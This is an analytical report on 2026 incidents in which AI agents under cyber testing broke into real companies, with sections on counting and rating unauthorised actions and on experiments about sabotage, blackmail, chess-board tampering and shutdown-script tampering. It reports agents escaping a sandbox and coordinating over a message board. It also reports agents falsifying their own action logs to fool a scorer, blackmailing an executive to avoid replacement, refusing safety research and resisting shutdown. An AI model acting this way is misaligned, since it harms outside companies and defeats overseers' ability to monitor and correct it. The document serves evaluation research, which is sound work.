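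Mythos 5 also took most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's test, so the two tests can be roughly compared. In Anthropic's evaluation, it worked alone and did not try to coordinate with other agents or conceal what it had done. In AISI's runs, agents built on the same model left messages for one another, and one rewrote its public activity when a stranger became suspicious. The tasks differed in too many ways to identify what caused the difference in behaviour, but the comparison does show that neither incident alone gives a full picture of how the model behaves.

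The third model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. When it could not reach its fictional target, it scanned roughly 9,000 targets online and broke into one company's application with well-known techniques. It had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and had wrongly concluded that it was on a replica. Later it noticed that the compromised machine was in a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without anyone telling it to.

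This was the best response of the four, but it came after the break-in. It may also have been due to chance, since the model usually continued when Anthropic restarted it from points in the same transcript.

Anthropic has examined the January incident less closely than the others, but its preliminary view is that it was no more severe. A version of Claude Opus 4.6 from partway through training tried and failed to abort its task, then broke into third parties' systems. If the harness offered no way to stop, the evaluators share responsibility for the agent continuing to act. They are less responsible for the break-ins, because an agent that cannot end a run can still do nothing until its budget runs out.

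These incidents cannot be used to rank the models, because each model had a different task and different evidence about where it was, and four of the seven runs used Opus 4.7. They are useful because they show that a false statement in the prompt did not fully determine what the models did. One model doubted the statement but then reasoned that its doubt was unfounded, another realised that its target was real and kept going, and a third stopped.

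They also show how long such a fault can go unnoticed. The earliest known incident dates from January, but nobody found the problem until late July. Anthropic contacted the three organisations affected by the first incidents it found, and the two it reached had not detected anything. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the evaluations, and monitoring the logs during them, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

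### The same fault at OpenAI, Google and Meta

The break-in that Irregular reported to OpenAI on 29 July closely resembles the Opus 4.7 case, and in both the prompt had ruled out internet access. OpenAI says the incident involved no sophisticated escape from the sandbox and that, by early August, Irregular had found no effects beyond the affected site's own data. OpenAI also says Irregular told it about related incidents involving other labs in the same testing environment. Since models from different developers made much the same mistake there, the environment was probably a large part of the cause.

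In May, a Google Gemini model was working on one of Irregular's capture-the-flag tasks, in which the fictional company again shared its name with a real one. The model broke into three companies' systems. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Irregular said the model should not have been able to get online.

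Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model had thought the three websites were within the scope of its test and had stopped each time it realised it had accessed a real company. If that is accurate, Gemini behaved more like Anthropic's research model than like Opus 4.7. But the claim rests on Google's statement, whereas outsiders can check Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 against a transcript the company released.

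The word "breakout" in the headline is misleading, because the model used a connection that someone had left open. Meta's model also used an open connection. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* quotes Meta as blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular that inadvertently gave the model internet access. Meta also said that the model had not escaped its sandbox or carried out a sophisticated attack.

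The model, Muse Spark 1.1, exploited a weakness in another company's security. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the model also changed the company's internal systems. The public radio station WUWM (2026) reported that Meta would not give more details about what the model did. The published facts make the route fairly clear, but they do not show whether the model realised that the company was real or what made it stop. The incident adds to the evidence that the testing environment was unsafe, but provides very little evidence about the model's propensity.

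It is less clear whose mistake the open connection was. Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. A source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for evaluations that typically had internet access. If so, one side could have considered the connection a normal part of the test while the other considered it a fault.

Which company caused the error matters for deciding who should fix the problem, but less for interpreting the agent's behaviour. An agent told that it is offline starts from a false premise either way. AISI's agents did not start from that premise, because AISI had given them internet access.

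### Agents broke out at OpenAI

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in one of its internal evaluations had left their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had publicly reported the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI discovered that its models had carried it out.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, where each task identifies a weakness in a piece of software that the agent must exploit to retrieve a flag. The instructions were stricter than those in the other incidents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they made clear that the agent should use only the intended weakness and that any other approach would fail. But METR notes that ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs are impossible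 to exploit in that way.

OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers. Its chain-of-thought monitors, which scan a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, did not cover these runs, though they covered much of the company's other internal work. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service. They found previously unknown flaws that let them use this service to reach the internet.

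OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days, and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through what was in effect a shared message board. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they exploited further unknown flaws, took control of servers and copied private data. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

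OpenAI first said that the models attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, and it reported that they had obtained solutions from Hugging Face's database. According to METR's later investigation, many agents already had a way to work out their flags without solving the task, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

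OpenAI says the scorer in its version of the test checked only for the correct flag, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores. Some agents had meanwhile researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts, all of it apparently experimental. The agents were therefore trying to hide earlier cheating as well as to cheat, which is more worrying than looking up an answer.

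A belief that everything was simulated explains much less of the agents' behaviour here than in Irregular's tests. METR reports that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that agents are willing to cross a known boundary than any of the cases in which evaluators had left a connection open.

The message board case is weaker evidence about what a single agent would do. The agents gave one another assignments, and a few coordinated the work of many others. One agent hesitated to attack a real company, then continued after another agent gave it the go-ahead. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, which may have made them more likely to treat such messages as legitimate instructions. No human ordered the attack, so the group acted autonomously, but many of its members were following orders from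 other agents.

Agents in very similar conditions did not all make the same choice. OpenAI describes some that read the board, judged the activity unethical and left, and others that tried to stop the transfer of private data.

METR believes that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances at the task but would give the others useful information. A test of one agent with a modest budget could therefore have missed the danger entirely.

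METR's findings have their own limits. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts to examine, most of them extremely long. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The agents made errors, and METR could not rule out that they had presented some events misleadingly. The broad account is better supported than the details, because the investigators could compare the transcripts with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

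No single intervention ended the attack. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including its main coordinators, stopped running at the same time, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's infrastructure and gained administrator access to a research cluster. An OpenAI security alert led to their discovery on 19 July.

There had been earlier warnings. An internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 4 July heavy agent activity crashed the internal software service, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. The leaders handling the crash did not know what the messages meant. Within days of evaluations resuming, agents created a new board and found new ways onto the internet. The behaviour returned after OpenAI had repaired the system, so it was probably not a one-off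 accident.

In retrospective tests, OpenAI found that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The sandbox had failed, but a working monitor could still have limited the damage. In AISI's test, a similar monitor might have caught the agent before it contacted anyone, even though the internet connection was authorised.

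### What each access route supports

The table groups the incidents by route. The Google and Meta incidents have their own row because the press accounts do not include the instructions given to the models.

| Access route | What the agent was told | What may be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Granted on purpose: AISI | Which networks to attack and which systems to avoid, but no rule on using the internet. Some prompts made the task look unsolvable. | Agents sometimes deceived and targeted outsiders without an instruction to do so. The runs do not show whether they could or would escape a closed sandbox. |
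| Left open by mistake: Anthropic, and OpenAI at Irregular | That it had no internet access. Anthropic's prompts did not say which systems were in scope. | Agents could break into poorly protected systems and often failed to respond properly to signs that these were real. This is weaker evidence that they would attack a target they knew to be outside the exercise. |
| Left open by mistake: Google and Meta | Not given in the press accounts | The faulty testing environment affected more developers' models. Google says that its model stopped on recognising real companies, but the evidence about propensity is thin. |
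| Obtained by breaking out: OpenAI and Hugging Face | To use only the intended weakness, and that other approaches would fail | A large group of agents with big budgets could defeat real barriers, and many joined an attack they recognised as outside their task. This does not show that one agent could do the same alone. |

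## Deciding which actions count and turning counts into rates

AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in its July 2026 test. Another reader of the same transcripts could defend a total near zero or well above 19, because the total depends on whose limits define "unauthorised" and on where one action ends and the next begins.

### Whose limits count

An action can violate an explicit instruction, the evaluators' unwritten intentions, a third party's terms of service, or the law. Often it violates some of these but not others.

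AISI's intended boundary was the edge of the simulated network. According to OpenAI, the agents had permission to attack the networks in the range and retrieve the flag, but not to interact with systems outside the range. The prompt stated only part of this, naming the permitted networks and several forbidden systems. The actions that AISI and OpenAI describe involved GitHub, its users and some outside network services, and nothing suggests that the prompt named any of those. A count of broken explicit rules might therefore be zero. If the list of permitted targets is read as forbidding attacks on anything else, the count would include the attempted attacks but not, say, opening an account with an outside provider.

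The intended boundary has the opposite problem. Taken literally, it forbids contact with any system outside the range, but AISI wanted agents to download tools and plainly did not count downloads. According to OpenAI, AISI counted the two GPT-5.6 Sol actions because they involved real accounts and services outside the boundary and the task did not require them. Whether the task required an action is a sensible test, but only someone who knows the intended solution can apply it. The faulty prompts made the task look unsolvable within its limits, so an agent given one of them had reason to think that some step outside those limits was necessary.

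AISI reports that GitHub confirmed breaches of its terms of service. An outsider can apply that standard without knowing what the evaluators wrote or meant. But terms of service also forbid fairly harmless things, such as opening a second free account, so a count of breaches would mix these with attempts to plant malicious code.

The law is even harder to apply. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes unauthorised access a crime only if the person responsible knows it is unauthorised. An agent is not a legal person, and the evaluators did not know what their agents were doing. A count of crimes could therefore be very low even if an agent had entered a stranger's database.

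AISI counted actions by intention, the natural choice for people who set a test. The counting rule matters even more for Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic's prompts set no explicit limit on targets, so none of the seven runs broke one, but in all seven the agent entered systems without the owners' consent.

### Actions, runs and incidents

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a diagram in which AISI summarised the most serious run. Over about 34.5 hours, the agent emailed two maintainers under invented names, made five file transfers and used a second account to vouch for its own code, among other things. Someone could count all this as one campaign of deception, or count each message and transfer separately and get more than 19 actions from this run alone.

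AISI says that its 19 cases arose primarily from one agent's sustained activity. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across nine runs, with at least one in each, so no single run can have contained more than nine. If each case belongs to one run, the busiest agent took at most nine of the 19, slightly under half, so "primarily" cannot mean a majority.

The word "incident" is also used inconsistently. AISI calls all ten of its runs one incident. Anthropic groups the four runs that hit the same company into one incident, so its seven runs count as four incidents. Comparing the two organisations' incident counts would show only how each groups its runs.

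### Rating severity

A plain count also gives every action the same weight. GPT-5.6 Sol's server carrying attack code never worked, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted it. It still counts as much as an attempt to trick a maintainer. AISI therefore assessed each event's potential to cause real-world harm. Rating the actual harm would have been less informative, because strangers' caution stopped the worst attempts.

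Severity ratings can measure things other than potential harm. In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.7's access to a real company's data as the most serious impact it had found. In September, Anthropic rated how worrying each model's reasoning and conduct were, on a scale from green to red. Opus 4.7 received one green and two yellows, while Mythos 5 received two reds and an orange. These findings are compatible because the July assessment concerns damage, while the September ratings concern how the models handled evidence and risk. Anyone who quotes "most serious" without saying which of these it refers to can make either model look worse.

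Thresholds also hide differences between runs. For its simulated tests, Anthropic calls an action severely harmful if the agent fakes an identity, plants a malicious file, deceives a person or breaks into a third party's system, so a run with a false name can count the same as one with a stolen database. Anthropic also has a model score biased reasoning from 1 to 10. This preserves more detail, but nobody has shown that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as that from 8 to 9, so averages of these scores may mislead.

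### How graders find actions, and miss them

Evaluators have to find an action before they can rate it. AISI used automated scanning and expert reading to review its 122 runs. CAISI was looking for cheating across many models and benchmarks and judged it infeasible to read every transcript by hand, so it used language models as reviewers.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), sets out a procedure for this work. The paper, written partly by staff of AISI, CAISI and METR, calls any automated method of finding patterns in transcripts a "scanner". Some scanners match fixed text, such as an error message, while others use a language model to judge what happened. In the paper's running example, models did unexpectedly badly on the 40 hacking tasks of Cybench. The researchers suspected that the models were refusing to take some steps, so they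 searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few refusals, but reading by hand turned up clear refusals that contained none of these words. Models of different generations also refused in different language.

A search for unauthorised actions can fail in the same way, and it is harder because the same command may be allowed against one address and forbidden against another. A language model can take account of this if it sees enough of the transcript. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading about five turns on either side of a suspicious moment. They also recommend sampling transcripts of different lengths, runs that ended close to a limit, and suspiciously quick successes, and oversampling rare but important cases. Oversampling helps reviewers find problems, but it makes a simple percentage misleading. If they read every suspicious run and only a tenth of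 the rest, they must count each run from the second group ten times when estimating a rate.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* runs both kinds of scanner over thousands of transcripts and checks their accuracy against human-labelled examples. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends it for finding out how often agents succeed or fail, and why. In October 2026, AISI released Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

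Even an accurate grader can produce a badly wrong rate when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 runs contain an unauthorised action, and that a grader flags 90% of these but also 5% of the other runs. It flags 90 runs correctly and 495 wrongly. The apparent rate is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate of 1%, and about 85% of the flags are false alarms. People can remove the false alarms by reading the 585 flagged transcripts, but this won't find the ten runs that the grader missed.

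Evaluators often check a grader by measuring how frequently it disagrees with people. In the joint exercise by government institutes, Seah and colleagues defined a discrepancy rate:

discrepancy rate = tasks on which the human and the model disagree / tasks that the human could label

This check is useful, but it can make the grader look more accurate than it is. The exercise left out tasks that the human annotators marked as not assessable, which were often the hard ones. The annotators could also see the models' verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree. And because the main figure compared only passes and fails, it counted partly and fully completed harmful tasks the same. Overall agreement can also be misleading when the behaviour is rare. In the example of the 10,000 runs, a grader that never flagged anything would disagree with people only 1% of the time. Evaluators of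 rare behaviour need to know separately what share of real cases the grader catches and what share of innocent runs it flags.

Anthropic relied heavily on language models as graders in its September analysis and could not check all their outputs by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict in both conditions will still show a difference between them. This holds only if the grader errs equally in both. It may err unequally when the comparison is between models, as the changing language of refusals suggests. A model's written reasoning can also lead a grader to conclude that nothing is wrong.

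Human readers also make mistakes. Anthropic first wrote that its internal research model had broken into several neighbouring systems. About a day after publication, it corrected this to say that the model had tried to break into several and had got into one. The correction would have lowered a count of break-ins but not a count of attempts.

### The numbers from July

AISI counted 19 actions in 122 runs, an average of 0.16 actions per run. This doesn't mean that 16% of runs included an action, because one run can include several. If the busiest agent had sent 200 more messages and AISI had counted each one, the same calculation would have given more than 100%. The average also depends on how finely AISI divided the agents' activity into separate actions.

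Estimating a probability requires classifying each run by whether the agent took at least one unauthorised action. It did in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8%. Even this figure depends on AISI's particular mixture of models. With more runs of Mythos 5 and fewer of the others, it would have been higher even if no model had behaved differently, so the results are more useful when reported separately for each model.

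| Model | Runs | Runs with an unauthorised action | Actions | Share of runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 3% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | up to about 7% |

A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the result. If evaluators repeated a test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate, provided that the assumptions behind the method held. The intervals for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol use a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

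(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For Mythos 5, p is 9/43, or 0.209, so the interval is 0.233 ± 0.119, or about 11% to 35%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when n is small and p is close to zero. For GPT-5.6 Sol's single run in 35, it would give a range from −3% to 8%, which includes impossible negative rates.

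For the five models with no unauthorised actions, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the true rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no unauthorised actions in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is approximately 3/n, which is about 7% for 44 runs. If the true rate were higher than that, 44 runs would produce at least one unauthorised action more than 95% of the time.

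This limit applies to the five models as a group. They averaged fewer than nine runs each, far too few to rule out a high rate for any one of them. A model with the 21% rate observed for Mythos 5 would complete nine runs without an unauthorised action about 12% of the time.

The intervals for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overlap, but there is still moderately strong evidence that their true rates differ, provided the runs were independent. If the true rates were the same, a split at least as unusual as nine runs against one would occur only about 2% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples.

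### Why the intervals are too narrow

The runs were not independent. iTnews reports that some agents reused accounts and credentials that earlier ones had left behind, in at least one case deliberately. One agent's decision can therefore cause several later runs to be counted as positive. GPT-5.6 Sol's only run with unauthorised actions was among those affected. If, for illustration, three of the nine Mythos 5 runs with unauthorised actions had them only because of such leftovers, excluding those three would make the comparison 6 of 43 against 1 of 35. A split that unusual would occur by chance about 12% of the time, instead of 2%.

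Statisticians allow for this kind of dependence with a design effect, the factor by which it increases the variance of an estimate. For groups of m related runs, it is

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the Mythos 5 runs fell into groups of five with a ρ of 0.25, D would be 2, and the 43 runs would provide only as much information as 21 or 22 independent ones. The interval would widen from 11–35% to about 9–42%. These values of m and ρ are invented, and a real estimate would need a record of which agents found which leftovers.

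The faulty prompts also add uncertainty that the interval doesn't include. If, for example, ten of the 43 Mythos 5 runs had a faulty prompt, and agents took unauthorised actions in six of those ten and in three of the other 33, the overall rate would still be 21%. But it would combine a rate of 60% with faulty prompts and 9% with sound ones. A new test with only sound prompts should then produce a rate of about 9%, which is outside the original interval. The formula allows for chance variation between runs under the same mixture of prompts, but not for a change in the mixture. If one model had received more of the faulty prompts than another, the prompts would account for part of the gap between their rates.

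The observed rates may also be too low for full-length runs. AISI stopped every run when it discovered the problem, and agents that were still working could have taken unauthorised actions later.

### Searching millions of logs

AISI's agents acted out of bounds often enough for AISI to observe it in a sample of 122 runs. Anthropic's incidents were so rare that staff found them only by searching old records, so both the numerator and the denominator of any rate calculated from them are uncertain.

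Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. By the end of its wider search, it knew of seven such runs and had scanned about 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 69 million. The apparent rate fell almost 3,000-fold even though the number of known cases rose.

The models were the same, but the larger collection included training tasks and tests unrelated to hacking. It also included the logs of subagents, which are helper agents that a main agent starts, so a single run could add several transcripts to the total. In most of the added transcripts, the agent had no route to a real system or no instruction to attack anything, so counting them lowers the rate of unauthorised actions.

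Even 141,006 runs is probably far too large a denominator. Anthropic selected these runs because Claude "could have" reached the internet, but most cybersecurity evaluations were isolated. If 1,000 of the runs had a working connection, six cases would be a rate of 0.6%. If only 100 did, the rate would be 6%. Anthropic has not published the number of connected runs, so its logs do not support a good estimate of how often its models attack real systems when they can.

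Counting every run with an open connection may still be too broad. In three of the four incidents, the agent looked elsewhere after trouble with its intended target. Opus 4.7 had failed to find the flag on its target, the research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a conflicting network address. An agent that retrieves the flag quickly has little reason to explore. Someone estimating propensity would want to count only runs in which the agent had an open connection and was stuck. Someone planning a company's security budget may find the number of incidents per year of testing more useful, and for that purpose the isolated runs belong in the total.

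The numerator is uncertain because the search may have missed cases. The first stage of Anthropic's wider scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed those transcripts, but not the other 472 million. If the first stage caught 90% of real cases and Claude caught 80% of the real cases it reviewed, the scan would catch 72% overall, and the estimated true total, based on the seven known runs, would be about ten.

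Anthropic reports that the scan found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring but limited evidence that it misses few others. A scan that caught only half of all incidents would still catch four out of four about 6% of the time, so the result doesn't firmly exclude a miss rate of nearly half. The people who built the scan also already knew what these incidents looked like, so it might be worse at detecting a less obvious break-in described in less alarming language. Anthropic was looking for cases "of similar or worse severity", so its count could leave out many milder unauthorised actions in the same logs.

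Reading a random sample of the transcripts that the first stage rejected would help little. If reviewers read 3,000 and found nothing, the rule of three would put the rate of missed cases below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 472,000 missed cases in 472 million. A better method is to plant known examples in the logs, including subtle ones, and measure how many the scan finds. This would estimate the miss rate for cases like the planted ones, but not for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of.

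### Comparing two models fairly

Neither AISI's July test nor Anthropic's incidents were a controlled comparison of models. In a controlled comparison, evaluators would give each model the same tasks, prompts, permissions and budgets, and run the models in random order. They would clear accounts, files and messages after every run so that no agent inherited another's work. They would write down what counts as unauthorised before seeing any results, hide the models' names from human reviewers where possible, and check the automated grader's errors on each model separately.

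Most of the temptation to take unauthorised actions arises in runs where the agent gets stuck. But comparing models only on those runs would mix the effect of the model with that of task difficulty, because a stronger model gets stuck on harder tasks. Evaluators can avoid this by deliberately closing the intended route in some tasks, so that every agent meets the same obstacle whatever its skill.

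Doing enough runs often takes more time and compute than any other requirement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 20% and 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, evaluators need about 200 independent runs of each model. For rates of 2% and 1%, they need about 2,300 of each, and a single run can last longer than a day. AISI has released a tool called optstop that continues testing where estimates are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. This can save a lot of compute, but evaluators have to fix the stopping rule in advance. If they stop whenever the gap between two models looks large, they will report many gaps that are due to chance.

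## How instructions and task design change what agents do

To find out what causes an unauthorised action, evaluators keep the model the same, change one feature of the test and see whether the action becomes more or less frequent. They keep the test the same only when they want a fair comparison between models. Suppose an agent deletes a message that recommends restricting it. It may be resisting the restriction, or it may have misunderstood which messages to keep. If it stops deleting the message after evaluators clarify its instructions, misunderstanding becomes the better explanation. If it deletes the message more often when its goals conflict with those of its operators, misalignment looks more likely. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, published in April 2026, uses this reasoning.

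### Varying twelve features independently

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports the full study, which placed 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces and collected 628,653 samples. Each workplace gave the model a chance to do something its operators would not want, such as hiding from the chief executive a message that recommended discontinuing the model. The researchers varied 12 features at random. They called six of these strategic, including a threat to replace the model and the prospect of human review, because they changed what a goal-seeking agent would gain or lose by misbehaving. The other six ranged from instructions about consulting people to incidental details such as the date.

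Varying the features independently let the researchers estimate a separate effect for each:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

Here p is the probability of the unwanted action, b is a baseline for that model and workplace, and each c is the contribution of one feature. Adding to the left-hand side multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), so the results are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.5 raises a 10% rate to about 14% and a 50% rate to 60%.

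Four features had the largest effects. Giving the model an explicit goal, such as promoting global cooperation, multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by roughly 1.5, and so did a conflict between the model's goal and its operators' aims. The other two features were instructions. Models misbehaved less when told to consult someone if uncertain or to avoid actions that people would disapprove of, and more when encouraged to act independently. The strongest version of that encouragement included the words "You Can Just Do Things".

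In tests that leave authority unclear, omitting instructions about when to ask people for permission affects how often the agent takes unauthorised actions, even if the evaluator thinks of the prompt as neutral.

The prospect of human review had only weak and inconsistent effects on what the models did. Whether the action would work also made little difference, for example when another person was going to catch the problem anyway. This is some evidence that the models weren't carefully weighing consequences. But Järviniemi and colleagues often used a subtle detail to convey whether the action would work, whereas they spelled out conflicts and threats over several paragraphs, so the models may have missed it.

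Even a large effect of goal conflict can have a more innocent cause than a model disobeying to pursue its goal. In one workplace scenario, a user asked the model to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but failed to send it much more often when there was one. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the models had often asked the user for clarification instead. The grader counted this as unsanctioned because the email didn't go out in time, but a cautious human assistant might have done the same.

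In the two workplaces with the highest rates, 51% and 48%, the researchers thought some models had misunderstood the task or the consequences of their actions. In one, the model reviewed transcripts from copies of itself and could recommend releasing the system despite evidence of cheating. A high rate there could reflect loyalty to the copies or poor reviewing.

The study's overall rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the models typically did nothing wrong in the first versions of the tests and the researchers had to alter the workplaces until some models misbehaved. Such adjustments can also bias comparisons. If researchers keep adjusting a scenario that contains a threat until a model misbehaves, and then remove the threat, the rate of misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the adjustments were tuned to the version with the threat. Järviniemi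 and colleagues reduced this problem by trying out each adjustment on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. That makes their comparisons more reliable, but the workplaces remain unusually tempting. The newest models they tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are older than the models in the July 2026 incidents.

### Looking for sabotage, then starting it

Another group at AISI tested whether models would quietly sabotage safety research and found no instances of it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company, with opportunities for such sabotage. The models were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the research would change the model itself or a different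 one, and whether the model worked alone.

An automated grader flagged a few runs as sabotage, but people read a sample of these and found only false alarms. The two newer Claude models did often refuse to help, mainly because they objected to the purpose of the research, such as making models less autonomous. Whether the research would change the model itself made no overall difference to refusals. When a model working alone stopped without doing the task, an automatic message asked it to continue, and after two or three of these messages some models reconsidered and complied.

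In the same tests, a scenario could change in ways its designers didn't intend. Souly and colleagues used an AI model to play the user and the tools, and told it to look for misalignment. It sometimes changed a harmless task, improving a model's maths, into teaching models to solve students' homework for them. The tested models sometimes refused to do the changed task.

In April 2026, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported results for newer models on 297 scenarios. Again, no model sabotaged the research unprompted. AISI also added a continuation test, in which a separate model wrote the beginning of a sabotage attempt, including the reasoning behind it. The researchers cut the attempt off at various points, gave it to the tested model as the history of its task, and checked whether the model exposed the sabotage or continued it.

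| Model | Unprompted sabotage | Actively continued sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None found | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None found | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None found | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None found | 0% |

The 7% is the chance that Mythos Preview continues a sabotage attempt that has already started, not the share of research projects it would sabotage. If a model starts an attempt in one run in 10,000 and continues 7% of those attempts, it will both start and continue one in about one run in 143,000.

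The continuation rate matters more when an agent takes over work that it did not begin. AISI gives the example of a company where one model inherits another's task. In the July 2026 incidents at AISI and OpenAI, some agents similarly built on what others had started. If one agent starts misbehaving, many others can inherit a history that contains its misbehaviour.

An innocent failure to notice the sabotage is a poor explanation for why Mythos Preview continued it. In the runs where it continued after a history containing explicit reasoning about sabotage, it reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as benign 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know what causes the difference.

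A perfect score on AISI's test does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Opus 4.7 never continued the sabotage in that test, but it attacked a real company in four of Anthropic's hacking runs. The histories in AISI's test included an explicit harmful intention, whereas in the hacking task the model had an authorised reason to attack something and was given false information about where it was.

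### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, June 2025), the best-known experiment on goal conflict, gave 16 models control of the email at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it with a system that had a different goal, and that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs.

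The researchers then tested the two possible motives separately. When they gave the models no goal of their own and said that the replacement would have the same priorities, most models still resorted to blackmail, so the threat of replacement was enough. In another scenario, a goal conflict without a threat was enough to make models leak confidential documents. Järviniemi and colleagues, who later adapted three of their 11 workplaces from this study, also found that threats and conflicts increased misbehaviour, but the effect of threats was less consistent across combinations of model and workplace. The strong effect of replacement in the blackmail scenario may therefore be due in large part to the details of that scenario.

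The results also varied with whether the model treated the story as real. When the prompt asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model had written instead of assigning the belief. Whatever led the model to one conclusion may also have influenced its behaviour directly.

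Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure, as Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp*. The 96% rate applies to a model that has been threatened, given leverage and left with few alternatives.

### When the permitted route is closed

Evaluators can also vary whether an agent has any permitted way to succeed. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues review, researchers had models play chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. Some models edited the file that recorded the position of the pieces, and did so more often after the researchers told them that normal play could not win. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek R1 in 8%.

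Telling a model that normal play can't win removes the prospect of an honest win, and it may also suggest that the researchers want to see something other than normal play. A second version of the prompt could separate these effects by adding that losing is acceptable. If the model then stopped cheating, the original prompt had probably led it to treat winning by any means as its task.

AISI faces the same difficulty with its July incident, where some misconfigured prompts made the task look impossible. In a statement quoted in Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, AISI said that its design choices and configurations partly "enabled the behaviour".

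### The dispute over shutdown tests

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risky AI behaviour, ran the most disputed of these experiments in 2025. Each model had to solve simple maths problems by typing commands on a computer. Partway through, it received a message that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. The model could let this happen or tamper with the shutdown script. In the initial experiments, o3 tampered with the script in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down", o3 and two other OpenAI models still sometimes tampered with it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

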